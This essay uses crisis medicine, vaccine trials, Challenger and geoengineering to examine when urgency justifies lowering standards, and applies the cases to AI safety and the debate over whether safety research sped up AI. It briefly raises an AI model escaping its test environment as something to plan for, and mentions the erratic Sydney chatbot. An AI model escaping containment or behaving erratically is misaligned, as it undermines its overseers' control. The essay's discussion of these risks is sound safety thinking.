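Crisis standards change how doctors share out treatments they already know work. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors had no proven treatment, and many hoped the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine would work. On 28 March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for some hospital patients who could not join a trial. Under the emergency rules, the agency needed only a reasonable belief that the drug might be effective and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks.

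The evidence was thin. Laboratory tests were encouraging, and Gautret, Raoult and colleagues had reported that the drug cleared the virus quickly in a French study of 36 patients. But they had not assigned the treatments at random, and they left six treated patients out of the analysis, although three of them had gone into intensive care and one had died. The journal retracted the paper in 2024.

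Meanwhile, researchers at Oxford had started a trial called RECOVERY. They drafted the protocol on 10 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, nine days before the American authorisation. The trial compared several treatments at once in 176 British hospitals. A computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of the drugs. About twice as many patients were assigned to usual care alone as to each drug.

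The researchers kept the random assignment, the comparison group, the ethical review and an independent committee to watch the results. They saved time by simplifying the rest of the trial. They used short consent forms and gave no placebos, so doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug. Hospital staff filled in one brief form when a patient died or went home, or after 28 days. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days, which is hard to misjudge even for someone who knows the treatment.

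| Deaths within 28 days | Usual care | Usual care plus the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 25.7% | 22.9% |
| Dexamethasone, patients on ventilators | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| Dexamethasone, patients on oxygen only | 26.2% | 23.3% |
| Dexamethasone, patients on neither | 14.0% | 17.8% |

On 5 June the researchers announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, and the FDA withdrew its authorisation ten days later. The next day the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives, preventing about one death for every eight patients treated on ventilators. Doctors had disagreed about steroids, and the World Health Organization had advised against using them routinely for COVID-19. Among patients who didn't need oxygen, the death rate was higher with dexamethasone. That gave doctors a reason not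 to use it for them, although the difference could be due to chance.

The FDA could cancel the authorisation in a day, but by then patients had lost weeks in which they might have taken something better. The American decision also produced almost no evidence about the drug's effectiveness. The British trial gave some patients the same drug within days, and eleven weeks later doctors knew whether it worked.

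### Should a crisis lower the standard of evidence?

In the spring of 2020, Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who study research ethics, argued in the journal *Science* against what they called "pandemic research exceptionalism". They rejected the idea that weak evidence now is better than strong evidence later. Weak studies use up patients and staff that better studies need, and a false positive result can lead doctors to adopt a useless treatment that they are then reluctant to give up.

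They also denied that doctors betray their patients by assigning treatments at random. If experts don't know whether a drug helps, nobody in the comparison group is missing a treatment known to be better. They objected to letting each research group design its own small study, because many nearly identical studies then compete for the same patients.

RECOVERY's results support their point about size. In a trial of 100 patients, half of them on dexamethasone, the drug would have prevented one or two deaths, too few to distinguish from chance. RECOVERY's dexamethasone comparison included enough patients for 64 such trials, none of which could have settled the question alone.

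Their other main example was the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which began in 2014. Most studies of treatments had no randomly assigned comparison group. One randomised trial tested the antibody mixture ZMapp in 72 patients. Of those who received it, 22% died, compared with 37% of those who didn't, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. In a larger randomised trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019, about half the patients on ZMapp died, compared with about 35% on either of two newer antibody treatments. Doctors who had relied on the earlier result would have kept using a less effective drug.

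The case for emergency access starts with a patient who is likely to die and cannot join a trial. Refusing that patient the drug teaches no one anything, and the patient may reasonably accept a large risk for a small chance of survival. Delay can also be deadly when a treatment works. In a 1986 trial of the AIDS drug AZT, 19 of 137 patients on placebo died, compared with one of 145 on the drug. The organisers stopped the trial early, and more than 4,000 patients received AZT before its approval in March 1987.

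AZT's supporters could cite a trial when they widened access, but American doctors gave COVID-19 patients blood plasma from recovered patients without that kind of evidence. By August 2020 they had treated more than 70,000 people in a special access programme with no randomised comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the plasma had saved lives. The RECOVERY trial later randomised about 11,500 patients to plasma or usual care, and 24% died in each group. The American programme could have answered the question itself if it had randomised even a fifth of its patients.

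Doctors can therefore provide emergency access to a drug and still gather good evidence if they offer a trial wherever they can run one and give the drug outside it only where they can't. The FDA put that condition on hydroxychloroquine, but it did not make sure that enough American patients had a large trial to join. Similarly, if a funder trying an unproven AI safety programme has 40 suitable applicants for 20 places, it can choose among them by lottery without delaying anyone and compare the two groups a year later.

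### Risking money instead of safety

Vaccine developers normally test a vaccine for safety in dozens of people, then in hundreds, then test whether it works in thousands, and only build up production when the results look good. In 2020 they saved time by overlapping these stages, and governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

Pfizer and BioNTech began the main part of their vaccine trial on 27 July 2020 and eventually enrolled about 43,000 people. Eight people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19 during the period used to measure efficacy. The FDA had also asked for safety data covering at least two months after the last dose for half the participants. It authorised the vaccine on 11 December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

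Some of the spending was wasted. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine, but the developers abandoned it in December 2020 because it caused false positive results in HIV tests. Merck abandoned two vaccines the following month. These failures were expensive, but none of the three vaccines was given to the public.

During a pandemic, building a vaccine factory before the trial results arrive can be well worth the money. Suppose the factory costs $1 billion and is useful only if the vaccine works, which has a 30% chance. Building it early wastes $700 million on average, but makes the vaccine available six months sooner if it works. The company still sees the trial results before anybody outside the trial gets an injection.

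Facing the same urgency, Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020 after trials in 76 people, without waiting for the large trial to begin. If none of 76 people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 25, whereas seeing no cases in 20,000 people would mean it is probably below one in 6,700. Sputnik V's developers later reported that it was highly effective, but officials could not have known that when they approved it.

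Even large trials miss rare harms. AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in roughly one or two of every 100,000 people after a first dose, too few for the trials to detect. Doctors noticed the clots only because health agencies kept collecting reports after the launch, and several countries then restricted the vaccine to older people. AI developers also need to monitor their models after release, because testing beforehand can miss rare harms.

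### The epidemic that never came

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccination began on 1 October and had reached more than 40 million people when the government suspended it on 16 December. The strain had not spread beyond Fort Dix, and the vaccine was causing about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse or kill, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

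Accepting that risk may have been reasonable in March, if anyone had known about it. Suppose an epidemic would have killed one in 1,000 people and the vaccine would have prevented half of those deaths. Vaccinating 40 million people would then have saved 20,000 lives. The vaccine caused about 400 extra cases of the syndrome, and if one in 20 of those patients died, it killed about 20 people. Counting only deaths, the campaign was worthwhile if the chance of an epidemic was at least one in 1,000. This calculation leaves out the money, the disability and the lost trust in vaccination, but it shows that vaccinating can be a good decision even if the epidemic never comes.

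By October the case for vaccinating was weaker, because months of searching had not found the virus spreading. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding more in March than they had to. Officials needed to order the vaccine then, because it took months to make, but they could have waited to decide whether to inject it. At least one adviser suggested stockpiling it until the virus spread. Neustadt and Fineberg also found that nobody had made plans to reconsider the decision.

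Stockpiling had a drawback, because the campaign needed eleven weeks to reach 40 million people and influenza can cross a country faster than that. But officials could have set a date in September to review the decision, and decided beforehand what they would do if no new cases had appeared. Winter and Bullock separate the two decisions in the same way in their advice on AI, which is to build capacity now and leave heavy regulation for later.

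### Checklists in a crisis

Hurried people also leave out steps they meant to take. In 2013 Arriaga and colleagues tested written checklists with 17 operating-room teams in a total of 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe allergic reactions. Each team handled some emergencies with a checklist and others from memory, in a random order. The teams missed 6% of the key life-saving steps with checklists and 23% without them, and every team did better with checklists.

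The patients were mannequins, so the trial cannot show how many lives checklists save. But it is good evidence that a written procedure can help experienced professionals when they have very little time to act. The researchers had taken the time beforehand to decide which steps mattered in each emergency. An AI developer can likewise prepare for a model escaping its test environment by writing down who will stop it, which access they will cut off and whom they will tell.

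### Where the comparison with AI fails

Ambulance crews sort injured people every day, so an error in one case can improve the rule for the next. Advanced AI may arrive only once, but some of the work leading up to it repeats, including grants, model releases and alarms from monitoring systems. A funder that fast-tracks 100 grants could pick ten at random for a full investigation and see how often the fast decision was wrong.

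Without that kind of record, nobody in AI can set limits like the 5% and 35% that American trauma guidance uses. Hospitals learn of a missed injury when the patient gets worse, but developers have no comparable count of dangerous models that passed their safety tests, because a fault may appear only in circumstances the tests didn't cover. They also can't say how much worse releasing one dangerous model is than delaying ten safe ones, while a trauma surgeon can at least compare death rates.

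Medical feedback is fast as well. In the RECOVERY trial, researchers needed only 28 days to find out whether each patient had survived. Researchers could also check the effects of changes to Ontario's trauma system, though this took longer. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) followed 281,268 injured patients and found that undertriage fell by 15.2% as soon as new criteria came in, then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years, so most of the improvement disappeared. An AI law or a new research organisation may take years to show results, and someone with a two-year timeline may never see them.

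Crisis care also depends on an authority that can declare an emergency and end it. Idaho's main statewide declaration lasted 67 days. People with short timelines may feel they are in an emergency for years, so an exception they make today can become their normal practice. A hospital in Idaho had to ask the state for permission to lower its standards, and the state asked a committee, but a funder, campaign or AI developer can usually lower its own standards without outside approval.

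## How can a real reason to hurry be told from an excuse?

Someone who can lower their own standards without asking anybody also has to judge for themselves whether they really need to hurry. Being in a hurry may make that judgement worse, and they may have other reasons for wanting to go ahead.

### What hurry does to people

In December 1970 two Princeton psychologists tested whether hurry stops people from helping a stranger (Darley and Batson, 1973, *From Jerusalem to Jericho*). They sent seminary students to a neighbouring building to record a short talk, either about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a wounded man, or about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, some that they should go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway,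 who coughed and groaned.

Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those who were late. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference. Several times, a student on his way to discuss the parable stepped over the man.

Only 40 students took part. The percentages correspond to five helpers out of eight, ten out of 22 and one out of ten, so one more helper among the late students would have doubled their rate. The study is reasonable evidence that hurry reduces helping, but the sample is too small to give a good estimate of the size of the effect.

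The interviews afterwards are more useful here. Some hurried students realised only later that the man might need help. Others seemed to have noticed at the time and decided to keep going, and were anxious afterwards. Darley and Batson put their decision down to "conflict, rather than callousness", because the experimenter was also depending on them to arrive.

People working to an AI deadline could fail in either way. Reminding them to take safety seriously may not be enough, since even the students who were thinking about the Good Samaritan often walked past. They may do better to decide before the rush begins which signs should make them stop, as operating-room teams do with checklists.

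Researchers have also asked whether hurry makes people less honest. In a 2012 experiment by Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer, participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. Those given eight seconds to answer reported higher numbers than those with no time limit, which suggested that some of them were lying. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, first with 428 people and then with 297, and found no effect of time pressure in either sample.

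Köbis and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, pooled many experiments that pushed people to rely on intuition, for instance by rushing them. People relying on intuition lied more when the lie harmed nobody in particular, an effect large enough to raise the share of liars from 30% to about 39%. When a lie harmed a specific person, relying on intuition had no significant effect.

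These results varied widely between experiments. Köbis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Capraro in which people under time pressure sent fewer deceptive messages. Since then, retractions and accusations of fraud have damaged confidence in dishonesty research generally, so it would be wrong to assume that people in a hurry are lying. But if the difference between victims is real, it is a concern for AI, because a skipped safety test usually endangers the public at large rather than anyone the developer could name.

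### Schedule pressure before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the rockets' joints. They wanted to wait until the rings were at least 12°C (53°F), their temperature on the coldest earlier launch.

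NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. It had already postponed this launch several times, and one of its managers asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers conferred in private for half an hour, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

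The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the people discussing the launch had looked only at the temperatures of flights on which the rings were damaged, and had seen no clear pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches with the rings at 17°C (63°F) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

Anyone with the flight records could probably have made that comparison in an hour, and waiting for warmer weather would probably have taken days. NASA had a schedule to keep, but a few days' delay would not have made the mission worthless. The engineers also testified that they normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. An AI developer makes the same switch if it first asks for evidence that a model is safe and then, as the release date approaches, for evidence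 that it is dangerous.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that years of habit explained the disaster better than pressure on a single evening. In her account, NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to regard damage to the rings as normal because earlier shuttles had survived it. If she is right, asking people whether they felt rushed would not have prevented the disaster. Someone also needed to track how often they had made an exception, and whether each one had made the next seem more acceptable.

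### What should an emergency change?

People worried about AI sometimes tell their friends that they have put parts of their lives on hold because AI is an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Anna Salamon argued that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it.

Skipping a night's sleep might make sense for someone with five hours to solve a problem, but not for someone with a year. Salamon compared skipping sleep, running up debts and calling in favours to borrowing from the future. How long a person can borrow depends on what they borrow. Someone who expects AI to beat top experts within 13 months can put off redecorating the kitchen until then, but can't put off sleep for that long.

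Her second point was that exhausting work is easier to justify when people know what it will achieve. A homeowner who will lose their house unless they pay the mortgage may be right to take an exhausting job, because they know exactly what the money will do. When nobody knows how to solve the problem, it may be better to protect general abilities such as health, broad knowledge and the trust of colleagues. She thought AI risk was a problem of this kind, and this was her main reason for advising against burnout, more than any belief that AI was far away.

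If nobody has thought of the best option yet, exhausting the people who might think of it is a real loss, even on a short timeline. Salamon's evidence that people become exhausted in this way is anecdotal. She could easily recall five people who had told her that AI safety or effective altruism had made them lose the ability to have serious hobbies or interests, but she had no comparison group.

In a comment below her post, she suggested that urgent claims may spread for reasons mostly unrelated to their truth. A message about an emergency gives readers a reason to share it at once, and people in a hurry are less likely to examine it first. She recommended treating "this is an emergency and you must do the following" almost as warily as a request for money, but stressed that this doesn't make any particular warning false.

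Suppose one problem in 100 is a true emergency, and every true emergency and one in ten of the other problems produce urgent messages. Then only 9% of urgent messages are about true emergencies. If readers checked the messages and stopped four out of five false ones, the figure would rise to 34%. Hearing the same warning from ten friends adds little if none of them checked it. So before people change their plans because a new AI forecast has alarmed everyone around them, they should find out what the forecast is based on.

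### Did safety researchers talk themselves into speeding up AI?

Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, accuses much of his own field of self-deception. Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that many safety researchers set out to advance alignment faster than AI's general abilities but did a great deal to advance those abilities. He gives examples from the leading companies, including these:

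| Work | Safety reason | What Ngo thinks it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models on human ratings, OpenAI | A first step towards supervising AI on harder tasks | InstructGPT and then ChatGPT |
| Scaling up GPT-3, OpenAI | Safety researchers need capable models to study | Faster progress towards AGI |
| WebGPT, OpenAI | A model that can look things up will be more honest | ChatGPT, which one researcher called "WebGPT minus the Web" |
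| Gopher and Sparrow, DeepMind | Language models are a safer route to AGI than game-playing agents | DeepMind's Gemini models |

Ngo argues that people can judge the effect of their own work only by comparing what happened with what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. Someone who wants an important or prestigious job can therefore imagine an alternative that makes taking it look helpful. This resembles the "comfortable improbability" that Yudkowsky warned about. Ngo thinks such reasoning went unchecked because people in the field were afraid to criticise powerful colleagues. He says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he himself joined OpenAI.

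Ngo is especially critical of arguments about an "overhang", a stock of unused resources that could let AI advance suddenly once somebody learned to exploit it. For example, computer chips might pile up for years before a better algorithm put them all to use. Some researchers concluded that faster progress now would be safer because it would leave less room for a sudden jump later. Ngo objects that people used this reasoning to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness. Each time, they assumed that a shortage of something else would slow AI down later, but no shortage will be left if they speed up everything.

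One commenter defended a narrower version of the argument, in which faster progress brings dangerous AI sooner but at a time when there are fewer chips. The last and most dangerous stage would then go more slowly, giving people longer to study nearly dangerous systems. The argument is coherent, but the commenter acknowledged that it could fail if impressive early systems attract more investment in chips.

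Jan Kulveit raised another difficulty. In early 2023, his research group in Prague had ideas for making language models more capable and chose not to publish them. He said that nobody gets credit for a step they didn't take, and the group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since improved. If that is common, groups that speed up AI will gain influence relative to groups that hold back, even if nobody deceives themselves.

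### The defence of human feedback

Paul Christiano led some of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argued that researchers had to try this simple method before they could make progress on harder problems. He also thought others would have developed it anyway, and that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

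Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race and had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano calculated that this was 2% to 5% of Habryka's estimate of total investment, and that it might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka answered that the money was more directly aimed at AGI than most AI spending, and so perhaps three to five times as harmful. Multiplying the two estimates gives three to ten weeks, although Habryka saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more.

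Two pieces of evidence suggest that RLHF made chatbots easier to sell. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to those from a model more than 100 times larger that had only learned from examples. Ngo faults Christiano for leaving this out. But OpenAI had trained the small model to please its raters, and Ngo conceded that correcting for this might greatly reduce the model's advantage. In early 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that often behaved wildly and apparently had no RLHF training.

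Neither result shows how soon another company would have started using RLHF, or whether the world would be safer if that had taken longer. One commenter on Ngo's essay guessed that the whole AI safety community had brought advanced AI forward by at most two to four years. No experiment could narrow that guess much, even though it covers many people's work rather than one person's.

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise AI on tasks people can't easily check, accepted part of the criticism. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he wanted evidence that they had, since without this kind of work today's models might be harder to monitor and more inclined to cause havoc. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably make the comparison this would require. He has always said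 he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he is more confident that nobody should give great power to people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend.

Ngo suggested treating an appeal to such comparisons as rationalisation by default, unless the person making it has shown unusual integrity. A commenter objected that this would rule out too many useful plans. Judging motives is also risky. Ngo withdrew an accusation that Dario Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling AI, after commenters gave evidence that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months. A person can have a selfish reason for believing something true, so it is better to examine the argument than to guess at the motive.

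### The "climate emergency" and solar geoengineering

Climate researchers have had a similar dispute about solar geoengineering, cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. One method would be to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally in 1991, and average temperatures fell by about half a degree Celsius the following year. Cutting emissions takes decades to have a comparable effect, so some supporters of geoengineering presented it as a tool to keep ready for a climate emergency, such as the sudden collapse of an ice sheet.

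Markusson and colleagues criticised this way of presenting it in a 2014 article, *In case of emergency press here*. They worried that talk of an emergency could make an extreme measure seem unavoidable and cut short ordinary political debate about it. The following year, Sillmann and colleagues argued in *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate* that scientists might not detect such a collapse in time, and that cooling the planet might not reverse it once it had begun. So even a tool that acts quickly can be useless in the emergency cited to justify it.

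It would also be an exception with no natural end. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so governments would have to keep replacing them for as long as greenhouse gas levels stayed high. If governments stopped suddenly, much of the warming the particles had offset would return within a decade or two.

Supporters of research had arguments that did not depend on an emergency. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen called for studies in 2006 because governments were failing to cut emissions, and he hoped that nobody would ever need the results. Joshua Horton, who wrote the 2015 article with Sillmann, supported research but thought its advocates should stop appealing to emergencies. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended spending $100 million to $200 million on research over five years, but insisted that it was no substitute for cutting emissions. Only the case for using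 the technology in a hurry needed an emergency, and Sillmann and colleagues found that case the weakest.

### Five questions about an appeal to urgency

People can examine an appeal to urgency without knowing anyone's motives. They can start by comparing how long the skipped step would take with how much time is left. If the expected time left is two years, a month's delay carries only a 4% risk of being too late. Someone who says there is no time for a month-long review should be able to explain why that risk is worse than the mistakes the review might prevent.

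Another test is whether they would take the step if they had twice as long. If they would, time is probably a real part of their reason. If they wouldn't, they may still have too little time, so they should say how much they would need. The funder choosing between a team that is 70% as good as the ideal one and a two-year wait would need 6.7 years to justify waiting. A developer that would refuse outside audits even with 20 years left has some other objection to them and should argue for that instead.

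A real reason to hurry will sometimes also justify steps that the actor dislikes. If short timelines are a reason for a developer to shorten its tests, they may also be a reason to share safety research with rivals or to put its best engineers on security. If careful reasoning went against someone's wishes half the time, it would lead to five convenient conclusions in a row only about 3% of the time.

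People who want to hurry can also ask whether they would accept the same argument from a rival. If a developer skips a test because its competitor is careless, the competitor may say the same about the developer. Ngo recommends that people imagine they are choosing for many others as well as themselves, partly because others may copy them.

Finally, does the exception have an end date, and has anyone recorded what they expect to happen? A funder could shorten its reviews for six months, write down how many grants it expects to regret, and publish the result. Ngo similarly wants people to state publicly which beliefs an important decision depends on, and to say so when they change their minds or those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

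The next table applies these questions to two cases. One is the decision to pay for COVID-19 vaccine factories before the trials finished. The other is the argument, which Ngo remembers Sam Altman making in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would reduce an overhang of chips.

| Question | Early vaccine factories | Faster progress to reduce an overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Is the skipped step long for the time left? | Yes, because waiting for results would have added months during a pandemic | Unclear, because the argument names no step that would take too long |
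| Would more time change the choice? | Yes, because manufacturers normally wait | No, because more chips would pile up in the meantime |
| Does it justify unwelcome costs? | Yes, because governments paid for doses that nobody used | It was also a reason to make fewer chips, but Altman later planned to raise money for chip factories |
| Would it be acceptable from a rival? | Yes, because more factories meant more doses | Doubtful, because if every developer sped up, investors might pay for more chips |
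| Is there an end date and a prediction? | Yes, because trial results decided whether anyone used the vaccine, and the FDA had said it expected at least 50% efficacy | No, because it includes no date or figure that could prove it wrong |

The vaccine factories pass, but the overhang argument doesn't. Altman may have been sincere and later changed his mind about chips, but then he no longer had that reason for speeding up algorithms and could have said so. The commenter's narrower version of the argument would do better if its supporters predicted how much longer the dangerous stage would last and how much the supply of chips would grow.

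An action can pass all five and still be a bad idea, because it also has to be better than doing nothing. Even in a real emergency, a government would have been wrong to build a factory for a vaccine that had almost no chance of working.

### When care is the excuse

People can also ask for more evidence because they don't want to act. In 1969 a tobacco company executive wrote that "doubt is our product", while the industry was publicly calling for more research into whether smoking caused cancer. In 2020 Lamb and colleagues listed 12 common arguments for delaying action on climate change. One was that we should reject any policy that isn't perfect.

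Too much checking can do harm even if everyone is sincere. In 1992 Lau, Antman and colleagues combined, in date order, the results of trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the blood clots behind heart attacks. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had already shown that it saved lives. Researchers ran 25 more trials by 1988, with another 34,542 patients, and the estimate barely changed. If half of those patients went without the drug, a tenth of that half died, and the drug would have prevented a quarter of those deaths, then about 430 people in the extra trials died who would have lived with it. The larger trials helped persuade doctors, but patients outside them were also going without a drug that worked.

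The same can happen with advice about AI. Rob Bensinger, commenting on Salamon's post, liked it but thought many people needed to hear nearly the opposite because they were asking too little of themselves. Winter and Bullock's advice to build capacity first and regulate heavily later could suit a company that never wants heavy regulation. If that company asks Congress to wait for a two-year study before passing any law, and the expected time left is two years, the deadline has a 63% chance of arriving before the study ends.

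The same questions apply to someone who calls for more study. They should say how long the study will take, what result would lead them to act, and what they will do if the deadline gets close before the study is finished. They should also be willing to demand as much evidence for measures they like as for measures they oppose.

A dispute over geoengineering research shows why the answers matter. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden to test their equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and several environmental groups objected. The project's advisory committee recommended consulting the public first, and in 2024 Harvard ended the project without making the flight. For people who wanted a say before the flight, a consultation was a real check that could have changed the plan. But it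 could only add delay for opponents who would have rejected the flight whatever the consultation found, because they objected to anyone studying the technology at all.
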